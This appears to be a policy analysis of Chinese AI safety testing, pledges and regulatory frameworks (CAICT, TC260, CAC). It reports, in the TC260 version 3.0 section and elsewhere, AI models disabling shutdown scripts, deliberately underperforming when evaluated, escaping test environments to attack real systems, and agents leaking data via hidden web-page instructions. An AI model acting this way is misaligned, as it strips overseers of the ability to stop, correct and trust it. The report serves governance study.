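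By about April 2026, CAICT had published no results for the frontier dimension. The tests it had announced for the first half of the year covered only part of version 2.0, and according to AI Safety in China, it was unclear when CAICT would test the rest.

The first results of 2026 covered on-device agents, which carry out tasks on a phone or other device. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many had trouble refusing unsafe or malicious tasks. This is an important gap for a testing system that began with a focus on content.

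For the round in June and July 2026, ChinAI picked out five of the tests on offer:

- the safety of coding models;
- the trustworthiness of platforms for developing large models;
- the safety of AI smartphones;
- the use of agents to automate security work;
- an "AI coding autonomy rate".

Only the coding test has an obvious link to severe misuse, and none of the five clearly tests for loss of control. The 2026 round also has its own five categories, including AI platforms and AI infrastructure, which don't match the five dimensions of version 2.0. A company could do well in that round without having taken any frontier test.

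### Fifteen coding models

CAICT's strongest evidence on a frontier risk comes from its 2025 test of 15 open-source coding models. Nine were from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu (now Z.AI) and two from DeepSeek. CAICT released the ratings in July and the full results in November.

To build the test, CAICT took pieces of code from real open-source projects, made risky samples from them and added attack prompts. CAICT's January report describes the resulting dataset as more than 15,000 items in nine programming languages, with 14 kinds of programming job and 13 methods of attack. The evaluators looked for malfunctions, such as faulty or invented code, and for misuse, such as help with writing malware. AI Safety in China reports these results for three kinds of task:

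| Task | Main findings |
|---|---|
| Text to code: writing a program from a description | Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts; 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes; models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced prompt attacks |
| Code to code: rewriting an existing program | Models resisted malicious rewriting 53.7% of the time |
| Code to text: explaining a program | Models made errors, but CAICT judged the potential for misuse to be lower |

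CAICT rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

The one-in-three figure is alarming, but it doesn't directly measure the risk of a large cyberattack. Attack code can work on a test machine and fail against a company with competent defenders, and a lot of malware is used for ordinary theft and fraud, which don't count as severe misuse. Measuring how much the models add would require the success rate of the same non-experts using only a search engine.

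In another respect, CAICT's test may understate the danger. It measures how often a model refuses, but someone who wants attack code can download an open-source model and retrain it to refuse less.

The figures also describe models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models are more capable. The South China Morning Post's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general use in April 2026 because of its unprecedented ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. A 40% refusal rate would matter much more in a model with that ability.

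### Reasoning traces and hallucinations

In CAICT and Ant Group's test of DeepSeek's R1, whether the 6% rate of sensitive reasoning is high depends heavily on the questions. That rate would be remarkable for prompts about cooking, but it might be low for prompts meant to draw out political or violent material. A model may also work out that it should refuse by reasoning about the sensitive subject.

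ChinAI reports another figure without a starting rate. According to CAICT, the rate of harmful output from a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 rose 200% when testers tried to induce such output. That is a tripling, which could be from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%, so a reader can't tell whether the problem is small or serious.

CAICT's hallucination tests are easier to interpret. CAICT distinguishes factual hallucinations, which evaluators can check against a library of known questions and answers, from answers that conflict with what the user wrote or with earlier parts of the conversation. It gives a hallucination rate of more than 10% for language models. ChinAI reports that all 15 models in one set of results exceeded 10%, though their rates varied widely. The early 2025 update covered only hallucination, and ChinAI wrongly inferred from it that the benchmark had narrowed.

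Hallucination is usually treated as a reliability problem, but in China it can also be a content security problem. *Chinese SafetyQA* (2024), a benchmark by Alibaba and CAICT, tests whether models know facts about law, policy and ethics. It argues that models produce illegal or unacceptable content partly because they don't understand the rules, and it calls the result "safety hallucinations". It lists government penalties, bad publicity and legal disputes as the consequences. All three fall on the company, which helps explain why a developer would pay for such a test.

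Sorted by the harm in question, CAICT's tests look like this:

| Test | Risk class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark, 2024 | Mainly content security, data security and social effects | Two items, on power and anti-humanity, come close to loss of control |
| Attack tests, late 2024 | Data and system security | They measure resistance to attacks on the model |
| Hallucination tests | Reliability | The harm is a false or inconsistent answer |
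| Coding models, 2025 | Reliability and, in part, severe misuse | Faulty code is a malfunction; malware could support a large attack |
| DeepSeek R1 with Ant Group | Content security | The concern is sensitive material in the reasoning |
| On-device agents, early 2026 | Content security; otherwise depends on the task | A malicious task could be anything from petty fraud to a cyberattack |
| Frontier dimension of version 2.0 | Severe misuse and loss of control | No published results by about April 2026 |

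### What anonymised results can show

CAICT rarely attaches scores to named companies, but readers can infer a little from the totals. In the coding test, 11 of the 15 models received a medium or high risk rating. Only six of the 15 came from Zhipu and DeepSeek, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have received one of those ratings. Readers can't infer how DeepSeek's two models did, because both could have been among the four that received the two better ratings.

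Anonymised results can show that a weakness is common. If most of the coding models in a sample from three leading developers pose at least a medium risk, regulators have reason to act even without knowing which model did worst. But a hospital can't use the results to choose a model, and a company with a poor score faces little pressure from its customers. Trends are also hard to interpret, because an average can improve just because CAICT tested different models.

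Voluntary registration makes this worse. A company can advertise a good certificate and keep quiet about a bad result, so the public will mostly hear about successes. The coding test is less prone to this bias, because CAICT could download open-source models without waiting for developers to sign up.

A sensible argument for anonymity is that CAICT needs companies' cooperation to test models that aren't open. Companies that expected public embarrassment might decline to take part, which would leave CAICT with less information about the industry. CAICT could keep companies anonymous in most tests but name any model that gave substantial help with weapons or large cyberattacks, because the public interest in knowing is much stronger in those cases.

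In its January report, CAICT also complains that the industry has no agreed test methods, datasets or measures, which makes it hard to compare results from different institutions.

### How CAICT compares Chinese and foreign tests

CAICT says that foreign tests stress frontier risks, while Chinese ones stress compliance. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT finds that the two groups use similar methods. For example, evaluators in China and abroad may both disguise a forbidden request to see whether the model will answer it, but their requests concern different subjects.

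The contrast fits CAICT's own benchmark before version 2.0, but there are exceptions on both sides. AILuminate, a test from the international engineering consortium MLCommons, covers 12 categories of physical and other hazards and is meant partly to protect consumers, according to CAICT's January report. In China, the Shanghai AI Lab's SALAD-Bench includes requests for help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. The contrast is therefore one of emphasis and doesn't show that Chinese researchers can't or won't test for frontier risks.

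Regulation explains much of the emphasis on content security. Chinese companies must pass a content assessment before launch but face no comparable assessment for loss of control, so they value tests that help them pass.

A newer project suggests this is still the case. In mid-2026, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, another body under the industry ministry, began recruiting companies and experts to build a separate safety benchmark. The South China Morning Post lists its six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. None is called "frontier", and "value alignment" in a Chinese text may simply mean compliance with official values.

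The new benchmark will cover 31 specific risks in five categories, the same numbers as the April 2025 standard for generative AI. The match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. If the centre is using the standard's list, it is building a tool to help companies comply with content and data rules, even though its notice says current frameworks can't meet complex safety needs.

### The AI Safety Commitments

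On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments that CAICT had drafted through AIIA. They included DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and iFlytek. By January 2026 there were 22 signatories. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) summarises the six promises:

| Area | What companies promise | Risk class |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Give resources to dedicated safety teams | No single class |
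| Model safety | Test models rigorously, for example by attacking them to find weaknesses ("red teaming") | No single class |
| Data security | Strengthen protection of data | Data and system security |
| Infrastructure security | Make AI software and hardware more secure | Data and system security |
| Transparency | Be more open and allow outside oversight | No single class |
| Frontier safety research | Advance research, particularly on agents and embodied AI, such as robots | Depends on the research |

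The last promise is less about frontier risk than it sounds, because "frontier" seems to refer to new kinds of technology. Research on the safety of embodied AI would include a project to stop a household robot from dropping plates. It might also include a project to stop agents from resisting shutdown, which, unlike the first, concerns loss of control.

The promises are also difficult to check, since a company could satisfy the first with a team of any size. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, are voluntary too. Concordia AI finds the two sets of commitments similar on transparency and basic research, but the Seoul commitments put more emphasis on defining thresholds for critical risks. Such thresholds give outsiders a standard to hold a company to, because the company has to state in advance which dangerous capabilities would be unacceptable.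 Three Chinese companies had also signed the Seoul commitments.

CAICT followed up by asking signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the promises, including how they organised their safety teams and what datasets they used for testing. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which both deal with frontier risks. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* records that CAICT and Concordia AI had already invited companies, in March 2024, to submit examples of good practice in managing the risks of frontier AI.

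### What the July 2025 disclosures prove

In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed what they were doing to keep the commitments, and AIIA published 43 of their practices on a website. That is few enough that, if each practice belonged to only one of the six areas, at most five companies could have had a practice in every area, because five companies with six practices each and 13 with one each would account for all 43.

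CAICT's January report doesn't break down the 43 by area, so it doesn't show how many concern frontier risks. Its examples are team structures, risk management plans, baselines for safety risks, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures. Any of these could cover severe misuse or loss of control, but they could equally cover lesser problems, such as a chatbot insulting customers. To count as a concrete measure against a frontier risk, a disclosure would have to state the danger and what the company does about it. For example, it could say that the company tests each new model for help with biological weapons and delays release if the model scores above a certain level.

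A company's own account of its safety practices is better evidence than its signature on a pledge. A company that describes its red-team method has probably given the subject some thought, and its competitors and former employees may notice if the description is false. Other companies can also copy good ideas from it. But companies usually choose to report what makes them look careful. An organisation chart can show that a safety team exists, but not whether the team has ever delayed a launch. A description of a testing method means little without the results and what the company did about them.

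CAICT seems to recognise this problem. It suggests that the industry should use controlled trials and work with third parties to test what companies do, partly to check that their disclosures are true and their measures work. It cites as a model a pilot in Singapore in which companies from several countries had their AI systems tested within a common framework and the organisers published a report. Such testing would be a big improvement on a website of good practices, especially if the testers could publish bad results.

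CAICT also released a China AI Safety Commitment Framework at the World AI Conference in July 2025. The framework added international cooperation and preventing frontier risks to the subjects CAICT wanted companies to agree on. It refers to frontier risk more clearly than the original promise about research did.

### The agent pledge of February 2026

In early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed a separate set of commitments on the safety of AI agents, again led by AIIA. The commitments were timely, as OpenClaw, an agent program that can act on a user's computer, was spreading rapidly in China. On 5 February, the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that some versions of OpenClaw posed relatively high security risks.

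In March, the national cybersecurity emergency team, CNCERT, issued further warnings about malicious plug-ins, known software flaws and web pages with hidden instructions that could make OpenClaw leak data. These are problems of data and system security. CNCERT also warned that the agent could misunderstand what its user wanted, which counts as loss of control only under Li Qiang's broad definition.

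The number of signatories is weak evidence of how safe their agents are. Tests of on-device agents from the same quarter are more informative, and many of the systems tested had trouble refusing harmful tasks. AI Safety in China reports that AIIA has since begun collecting best practices from the cloud companies that host OpenClaw and running its own security tests. A cloud company can restrict what thousands of agents do, regardless of what individual users choose, so AIIA can affect a large number of agents by checking a few companies.

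## Standards committee reports and regulators' frameworks

The CAC, the lead regulator, can stop a company from launching a chatbot. CAICT and the industry alliance can't, though they can test models and collect pledges. The standards committee TC260 writes many of the texts that guide the CAC's decisions. In 2024, TC260 described loss of control as an extreme scenario. By 2026, it listed deception and refusal to follow instructions among the defects of AI models. The test that companies must in practice pass has changed much less and still mostly concerns content.

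### Three versions of one framework

TC260 has issued its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. Each version classifies risks and suggests technical and managerial responses. All three have official English texts.

| Version | Loss of control | Content | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | An extreme scenario in which AI becomes self-aware | Deepfakes that mislead or defraud, discriminatory outputs | First version |
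| 2.0 (2025) | A new principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control | Still a major focus | Finer risk classes; principles for grading risks |
| 3.0 (2026) | The principle remains; deception and refused instructions appear as model risks | Illegal output, for example after an attack on the model | Separate classes for agents and for robots and other embodied AI |

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* likens version 1.0 of the framework to a "declaration" of goals and principles. Most of the risks in version 1.0 are ones any regulator might list, such as leaks of personal data, deepfake scams and lost jobs. It also included two frontier risks: AI giving malicious actors knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons, and AI "developing self-awareness beyond human control". AI Safety in China called this a substantial treatment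 of frontier risks. It was substantial for the country's first such framework, but the self-awareness scenario gives developers little to act on.

Version 2.0 kept the same structure and added detail, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The most important addition for frontier risk was the principle on preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Lab, called the change a "major leap" in a commentary on the CAC's website, quoted by China Daily. Wang argued that the aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, and that the framework should protect humanity's long-term survival as well as national security and social stability. The CAC's decision to publish the commentary is good evidence of how it wanted people to read the framework, but weaker evidence of what it would enforce.

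Sheehan and Singer also saw growing concern in version 2.0 about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, along with a continued focus on content. They regard the framework as a roadmap for later standards.

### What version 3.0 adds

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of national cybersecurity week. The official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released"), says the CAC guided the drafting and one of its technical centres took part.

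In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the principle on loss of control ends with the aim of keeping AI "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). It singles out agents and calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. The wording closely follows a speech that Xi Jinping gave at China's main AI conference that July. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that favours international coordination on AI, quotes Xi asking for the same four things in the same order. Repeating Xi's wording gives the principle political weight, but it also makes the principle weak evidence of what the technical drafters think.

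TC260's list of risks puts "behaviour that departs from expectations" alongside hallucination, under risks inherent in models. To complete a task, a model may acquire system permissions or outside resources without authorisation and get around safety controls. It may also deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

A box in the text gives three examples, which TC260 attributes to industry reports without naming any company:

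- Some models that received an order to shut down changed or disabled the shutdown script and carried on working.
- Some models noticed that they were under evaluation and deliberately did worse, or covered up what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- A model trying to raise its test score broke out of its isolated environment and attacked a real outside system.

The third example closely resembles the July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model breached Hugging Face. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to control models, interrupt them and trust the results of safety tests.

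TC260 puts the complete escape of AI from human control (脱离人类控制) in a separate class of "derivative" risks, along with AI's effects on society, the environment and ethics. It therefore treats misbehaviour already observed as a technical defect, and full escape as something that might follow from AI's wider development. CAICT's January report described similar experiments but placed loss of control in the distant future. TC260 connects the two more closely by naming properties that a tester could measure, such as whether an operator can interrupt a running model.

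The preface describes AI as already showing signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to make better AI, and raises the question of whether the pace and direction of progress could go beyond what humans can foresee and control.

Version 3.0 has a separate heading for cyberattacks. TC260 warns that people with little skill can now carry out complex attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language, which is severe misuse if the attacks are large. It also describes an agent that forms the intention to attack while pursuing a legitimate task. That counts as loss of control here because no human attacker is involved.

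Version 3.0 therefore belongs at the level of discussion on loss of control, since its evidence comes from others. Keyword counts are also unreliable for this text, because 失控, the usual word for loss of control, appears in a passage on warehouse robots and connected vehicles, where one faulty unit can disrupt a whole group.

The chapter on inherent risks still covers content security. It lists illegal output twice, once as the result of an attack that inserts instructions into a model's input and once as the result of bad training data. Agents take up much more space than they could have in 2024, with an appendix on managing their risks filling nine of the 48 Chinese pages.

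### What an English reader can find

The file for version 3.0 has 48 pages in Chinese followed by 82 in English. The Chinese term for "derivative" risks (衍生) is translated as "secondary" in the heading of the risk chapter but as "derivative" in the heading on countermeasures, so a reader who searches for only one of these words may miss either the risks or the countermeasures.

The policy database AGORA labels its unofficial English copy of the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* "enacted", which makes voluntary guidance look like a law.

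The World Internet Conference's bilingual report of November 2025 concentrates on frontier risks. According to AI Safety in China, an expert committee proposed a framework centred on the United Nations and discussed threats to human survival, misuse for weapons and loss of control. The committee wrote for governments and diplomats, so readers can't learn from its report what a Chinese company has to do before releasing a model.

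The working documents that remain mostly in Chinese are more practical and contain less about extreme risks. Someone who read only the official translations would therefore overestimate how much attention TC260 gives to frontier risks in its daily work.

### The 90-page report on agents

TC260's report on the safety of autonomous agents, published in spring 2026, is the best example of that daily work. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* summarises the 90-page report. The report divides an agent's abilities into perception, planning, memory and action, and identifies 11 threats across them, with measures against each. Most of the threats are near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another.

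Two kinds of measure go further: "behavioral scope and autonomy constraints," which limit what an agent may do by itself, and "system intervention mechanisms," which let people step in. AI Safety in China interprets them as showing some concern about losing human control. A company would want both anyway, for example to stop an agent from deleting its customer records. But the measures could still reduce the risk of loss of control, even if the drafters were thinking mainly about leaks.

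The report proposes eight new standards and gives priority to six of them over the next one to two years. The first is a basic security framework for agents. Others cover testing and evaluation, connections between agents, cooperation among agents, and the classification of agent applications by risk. The testing standard matters most here because it could turn a general worry about agents into a task companies have to complete. It would address frontier risk if it tested whether an agent accepts an order to stop, but not if it only tested whether an agent leaks passwords.

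The dedicated AI Safety Working Group that TC260 set up in March 2026 will probably have a large say in such choices. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Lab, and its vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a police research institute and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. AI Safety in China reports that at the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". Four days later TC260 published its priorities for the year:

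- grading the security of AI applications;
- assessing how mature companies' AI security capabilities are;
- services that imitate human companions;
- agents;
- safety guardrails;
- data security and personal information.

None of them names weapons or loss of control. Agents and guardrails could cover both, and that will depend on what the drafters write.

Other official guidance on agents is narrower still. TC260's draft guide to OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands on a person's computer, covers installation, configuration, use and removal. The Ministry of State Security issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for the same program and warned that it could spread misinformation, which is a content risk.

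### Responding to incidents

On 22 September 2025, one week after version 2.0 came out, TC260 issued guidelines for responding to AI emergencies. According to AI Safety in China, the guidelines set out how to classify, grade and handle security incidents but do not explicitly address frontier risks.

That is a surprising omission from emergency guidelines, since TC260 had just made preventing loss of control one of its principles. A team that knows how to isolate a faulty system, preserve its logs and alert the authorities would be better prepared for an escaped agent too. But a normal incident plan relies on the software shutting down when told to and not tampering with the logs, and an escaped agent might resist shutdown or alter the logs.

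### The CAC's warning of September 2026

On 1 September 2026, at a press conference for national cybersecurity week, Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, described five main risks of AI to a reporter from state television. 光明网's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) ("CAC: AI faces five main safety risks") reports all five. Sorted by harm, they look like this:

| CAC's heading | Examples | Risk class |
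|---|---|---|
| Inherent technical weakness | Wrong results after tiny changes to the input, opaque reasoning, bias | Reliability and social effects |
| Leaps in model capability | Easier cyberattacks; agents that escape test environments and attack real systems | Severe misuse and loss of control |
| New forms of application | OpenClaw and similar agents as a way into networks or a tool for spying | Data and system security |
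| Misuse and abuse | Illegal information, biology and genetics, fewer jobs | Mainly content security and social effects |
| Technological hegemony | Export controls, false test reports, values spread through training data | No single class; the last item is close to content security |

Wang said that people should be highly alert to the "extreme risk of loss of control" (极端失控风险), citing recent incidents at several technology giants, and described the risk from AI as moving from "generating harmful content" to "acting autonomously". This is a notable change of emphasis for the agency that polices online content. The evidence concerned AI agents that had attacked real systems, so the warning is more concrete than version 1.0's scenario of a self-aware machine.

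The passage on biology is weaker than English coverage may suggest. AI Safety in China headlined its brief on the statement "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks". In the Chinese text, Wang said that AI makes it easier to enter fields of high ethical risk, such as biology and genetics, and could lead people to cross the limits of research ethics. That description fits illegal editing of human embryos at least as well as it fits a terrorist making a pathogen. The statement does not refer to weapons or pandemics, so it barely counts as a mention of biological misuse.

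Wang's accusation that unnamed countries use false test reports to smear other countries' models could also matter for safety. Zhou had asked TC260's working group to explore ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results. That will be difficult if the regulator suspects that foreign evaluations are propaganda.

The clearest follow-up to Wang's warning was version 3.0 of the framework, which came 13 days later and is voluntary. On 17 September 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What version 3.0 focuses on") quoted Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's technical centre, on gaps in compliance testing. Wang Zhiwei wanted routine professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails, a list that does not include loss of control. The first two tests concern data and system security, and guardrails can serve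 almost any purpose, including blocking political content.

China also had new AI export controls by late October, when AI Safety in China analysed what they meant for open models. Export controls can restrict who receives a technology, but they don't by themselves require a developer to test whether its agents stop when ordered to.

### What companies have to test

Voluntary and binding documents cover very different risks. In practice, the April 2025 national standard for generative AI belongs with the binding documents.

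| Document | Force | What it asks for | Main risk class |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 standard | Recommended, but needed in practice | Samples of outputs checked against 31 risks | Content security |
| Rules on AI companions, in force since July 2026 | Binding | Intervention when a user is in danger; protection of minors | Social effects |
| AI ethics review measures, April 2026 | Binding | Review of projects by an ethics committee before they proceed | Depends on the project |
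| Framework 2.0 | Voluntary | Regular tests for possible loss of control, without a method or threshold | All five |
| Framework 3.0 | Voluntary | Self-assessment, outside verification and spot checks by regulators | All five |
| Agent report | Research | A future standard for testing agents | Mainly data and system security |

The companion rules show how specific Chinese regulation can be when the CAC decides to act. The CAC and four other agencies banned "virtual partner" services for minors and required parental consent for users under 14. AI Safety in China notes that the agencies also dropped a requirement for a human to take over the conversation in a crisis, such as when a user is thinking of suicide. Companies would have found that requirement hard to meet at scale.

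The ethics measures, which the industry ministry issued with nine other bodies, might apply to some frontier research. They require universities, research institutes and companies to have ethics committees, and certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts. A committee could ask whether a biological model might help someone make a toxin, but it could also approve the project after discussing only privacy. The measures came out five months before Wang Lihong's statement, so they can't be a response to it.

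A company that runs only the required tests could therefore check its model's answers about politics, discrimination and privacy without testing whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon or resist being shut down.

### Early drafts of rules, or expert language

Some observers think the frameworks show where binding rules are heading. There is a precedent in TC260's low-ranking 2024 requirements for generative AI, which a national standard replaced in 2025. The first framework also led to a plan for future standards in January 2025. Work on agents now seems to be developing in a similar way, from warnings to a research report and a list of proposed standards.

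Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told the state broadcaster CCTV that regulators don't have to wait for the standards. Version 3.0 of the framework is not mandatory, Wen said, but a regulator can use it as a yardstick when judging a company. The interview is reprinted in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI safety governance, upgraded again!"). A fuller copy, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), includes the interviewer's remark that the framework sets out forbidden acts in downloading and using open-source models. Although the framework is voluntary, a company that needs the CAC's approval may choose to follow these prohibitions.

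The people involved overlap as well. TC260's January 2026 draft guide to safe AI applications lists a Wang Zhiwei among its drafters and the CAC's technical centre among the drafting bodies, so the official who complained about missing tests very probably helps write the guidance. Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and two large banks also helped draft it, so companies hear about new expectations early and can try to soften them.

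The other reading is that experts write about extreme risks while officials enforce rules on content. The April 2025 standard supports this, because it omitted loss of control from its list of 31 risks even though it came out seven months after the first framework. But standards take a long time to write, and the drafters may have settled the list before the framework existed. The emergency guidelines are stronger evidence, since TC260 issued them just after version 2.0. By April 2026, TC260 had still not updated its plan for standards to match that version.

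A speaker on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* offers an explanation between the two, suggesting that the Chinese government had put AI safety much higher on its agenda by early 2026 but was still undecided about it. That would explain why the frameworks change every year and why the binding rules don't mention the frameworks' most serious risks. A broad AI law is not about to settle the matter either. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, the national legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft has appeared.

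There is good evidence that rules on agents are coming, but the evidence for rules on biological and chemical weapons is weak. Agents already cause problems that regulators understand, such as stolen data and broken networks, and TC260 has named the standards it wants. Weapons misuse has been in the framework since 2024, but there is still no test for it, and the CAC's latest statement treated biology only as a matter of research ethics. If regulators do introduce requirements against loss of control, these will probably first appear as ordinary rules on agents' permissions and emergency stops, perhaps in a standard that never uses the word 失控.

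## Technical articles in Chinese science and engineering journals

If Chinese regulators want tests for loss of control, computer scientists and engineers will have to design them. Some of these researchers described the danger of losing control of AI in a Chinese journal in 2021, three years before TC260's first framework. More recent articles in Chinese science and engineering journals deal mainly with attacks on models, leaked data and false answers. Chinese researchers publish much of their experimental work on deception and loss of control in English.

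### The 2021 paper on artificial general intelligence

*Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) warned that people might face major risks once AI could handle every kind of intelligent task. Its seven authors include Gao Wen, the laboratory director mentioned earlier, and Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor who has headed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a nonprofit research laboratory. The paper came out of a consulting project for the Chinese Academy of Engineering and appeared in the academy's journal, *Strategic Study of CAE*.

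A year before Huang and Gao's paper, Wang Yanyu (2020), at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' institute for the history of science, had already discussed how "strong AI" might become dangerous and why ethical rules and corporate self-restraint might fail to contain it. But Huang and Gao were prominent computer scientists, and they proposed technical remedies.

It traces the risk to three sources:

| Source | How harm could come about | Risk class |
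|---|---|---|
| Models that people can't explain | Nobody can confirm which factors influence a system's goals and decisions | Reliability |
| Unreliable algorithms and hardware | A design assumption fails, as when a number too large for its hardware brought down a European rocket | Reliability |
| Autonomous consciousness that people can't control | A system keeps improving itself until people no longer understand it | Loss of control |

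The third source treats self-improvement and consciousness as one danger, much as CAICT and TC260's first framework later tied loss of control to self-awareness.

The paper's best argument is that good conduct in early tests would not prove an AI system safe later, because the system could adapt its behaviour to its situation. It compares such a system to an employee whose aims may differ from the employer's and who knows more about the work. The paper also uses Nick Bostrom's idea of a "treacherous turn", in which a system obeys people while it is weak and stops once it is strong. Experiments like those CAICT reported in January 2026, in which models behaved better under test, have since made this argument much less speculative.

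Some of the remedies are close to ordinary engineering. Developers would write explicit rules limiting what a system may do, and a separate monitor would compare its actions with what people expect and interrupt it if necessary. The paper also calls for standards for model design, training methods, data and security. Other remedies concern the system's motives. Following Bostrom, the paper lists four options: specifying rules or goals directly, giving the system limited ambitions, starting with a system whose motives are already acceptable, or specifying a process for working out the right norms. It acknowledges that goals are hard to write down, since an AI told to make people smile might do it by stimulating their facial muscles.

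Logogram's newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds the paper meandering and sometimes confused. For example, the paper calls evolutionary algorithms a feasible way to give AI human values, then says in the next paragraph that reproducing the evolution of those values would be extremely difficult without simulating a whole brain. The criticism is fair, and the paper also contradicts itself by recommending AGI that can "learn to learn" but concluding that AGI should serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative.

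Thirteen of the paper's 23 references are in Chinese, but its theory of how control might fail comes largely from Bostrom. The Chinese references include a 2018 exchange in a computing magazine, which the paper cites for machine-learning researcher Zhou Zhihua's view that mainstream scientists were not aiming for AGI and should not actively pursue it, and for Huang's reply that humanity would not settle for weak AI. The paper also criticizes Chinese academics and companies for paying more attention to developing AI than to the security of AGI.

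The same journal issue also covered the other kind of frontier risk, severe misuse. In *AI-Enabled Cyberspace Attacks*, Fang, Shi and colleagues (2021) forecast large autonomous denial-of-service attacks, more convincing impersonation and better-targeted malware. They expected later attacks to cooperate with one another and evolve. They advised strengthening defences, sharing security data and building capabilities to match an attacker's.

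### What came of it

Huang kept talking about the danger. In 2023 he signed the open letter that called for a six-month pause in developing models larger than GPT-4. By mid-2025, according to Logogram, he preferred to speed up defences, arguing that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt the spear. But BAAI has not become a major producer of safety research. Logogram credits the Shanghai AI Lab, under Zhou Bowen, with much of China's best work on testing for dangerous capabilities.

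The Shanghai lab's interests seemed different in 2022, when its governance centre and Fudan University published *通用模型的伦理与治理* ("Ethics and governance of general-purpose models") in a Chinese Academy of Sciences journal. The paper covers the challenges of uncertainty, truthfulness, reliability, bias, toxicity, fairness, privacy and the environment. Most of these belong under reliability and social effects.

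In 2022, Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research at Tsinghua University, told a conference that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. He was describing how hard neural networks are to control, and he stressed the present dangers of bias and deepfakes. He dismissed the idea that using AI to create weapons was a risk at that time.

### Attacks on models

Five Chinese-language articles from 2025 and 2026 illustrate what engineers now publish, but another five could show a different balance between frontier risks and content security.

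The longest article, at 40 pages, is *Survey on Security and Privacy Risks in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), in the *Journal of Computer Research and Development*. It reviews research on attacks such as poisoned training data, backdoors and inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. Because *anquan* can mean either "security" or "safety", the survey includes the English words in the Chinese text. It uses "security" to mean protecting a model's integrity and availability, and "safety" to mean preventing the model from harming its users, its operators or the environment.

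The second article, *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance*, is a policy study by Jia Kun of Guangzhou University and four co-authors, including Fang Binxing, who led the 2021 paper on cyberattacks. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 523 cases and divided them into 28 types of risk. They attributed 255 to a model's own weaknesses and 268 to outsiders who attack or exploit it.

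Both articles offer a full list of risk types, so their taxonomies can be sorted by harm:

| Risk class | Jiang and colleagues, 13 types | Jia and colleagues, 28 types |
|---|---|---|
| Content security | 1 | 2 |
| Data and system security | 11 | 19 |
| Reliability and social effects | 0 | 7 |
| Severe misuse | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of control | 0 | 0 |
| No single class | 1 | 0 |

The unclassified type is "malicious use", which Jiang and colleagues illustrate with malicious code and phishing software. Either could be used in a large cyberattack, but the survey emphasizes the legal and moral trouble that malicious use could cause for whoever deploys the model.

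Some of the sorting is debatable. If the four types of prompt manipulation in Jia and colleagues' list counted as content security, that class would rise from two to six and data and system security would fall to 15, but the counts for frontier risk would still be zero. Jia and colleagues also consider content when they grade attacks. For at least five of the 18 types of attack or abuse, their example of a high risk is a model that produces illegal, prohibited or sensitive material. Fang's 2021 paper was about attacks that use AI, whereas the newer article is mostly about attacks on AI.

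### A risk score with no place for catastrophe

Jia and colleagues did original work, though they did not test how models behave. They had six language models, including DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, fill in a standard card for each case, with its causes, effects and possible remedies. Three human experts then reviewed the cards on which the models disagreed. In a trial on 100 cases, this process raised a standard measure of agreement between labels from 0.74 to 0.89. Agreement is useful but doesn't prove that the labels are right, because no human would review a card if all six models overlooked the same danger.

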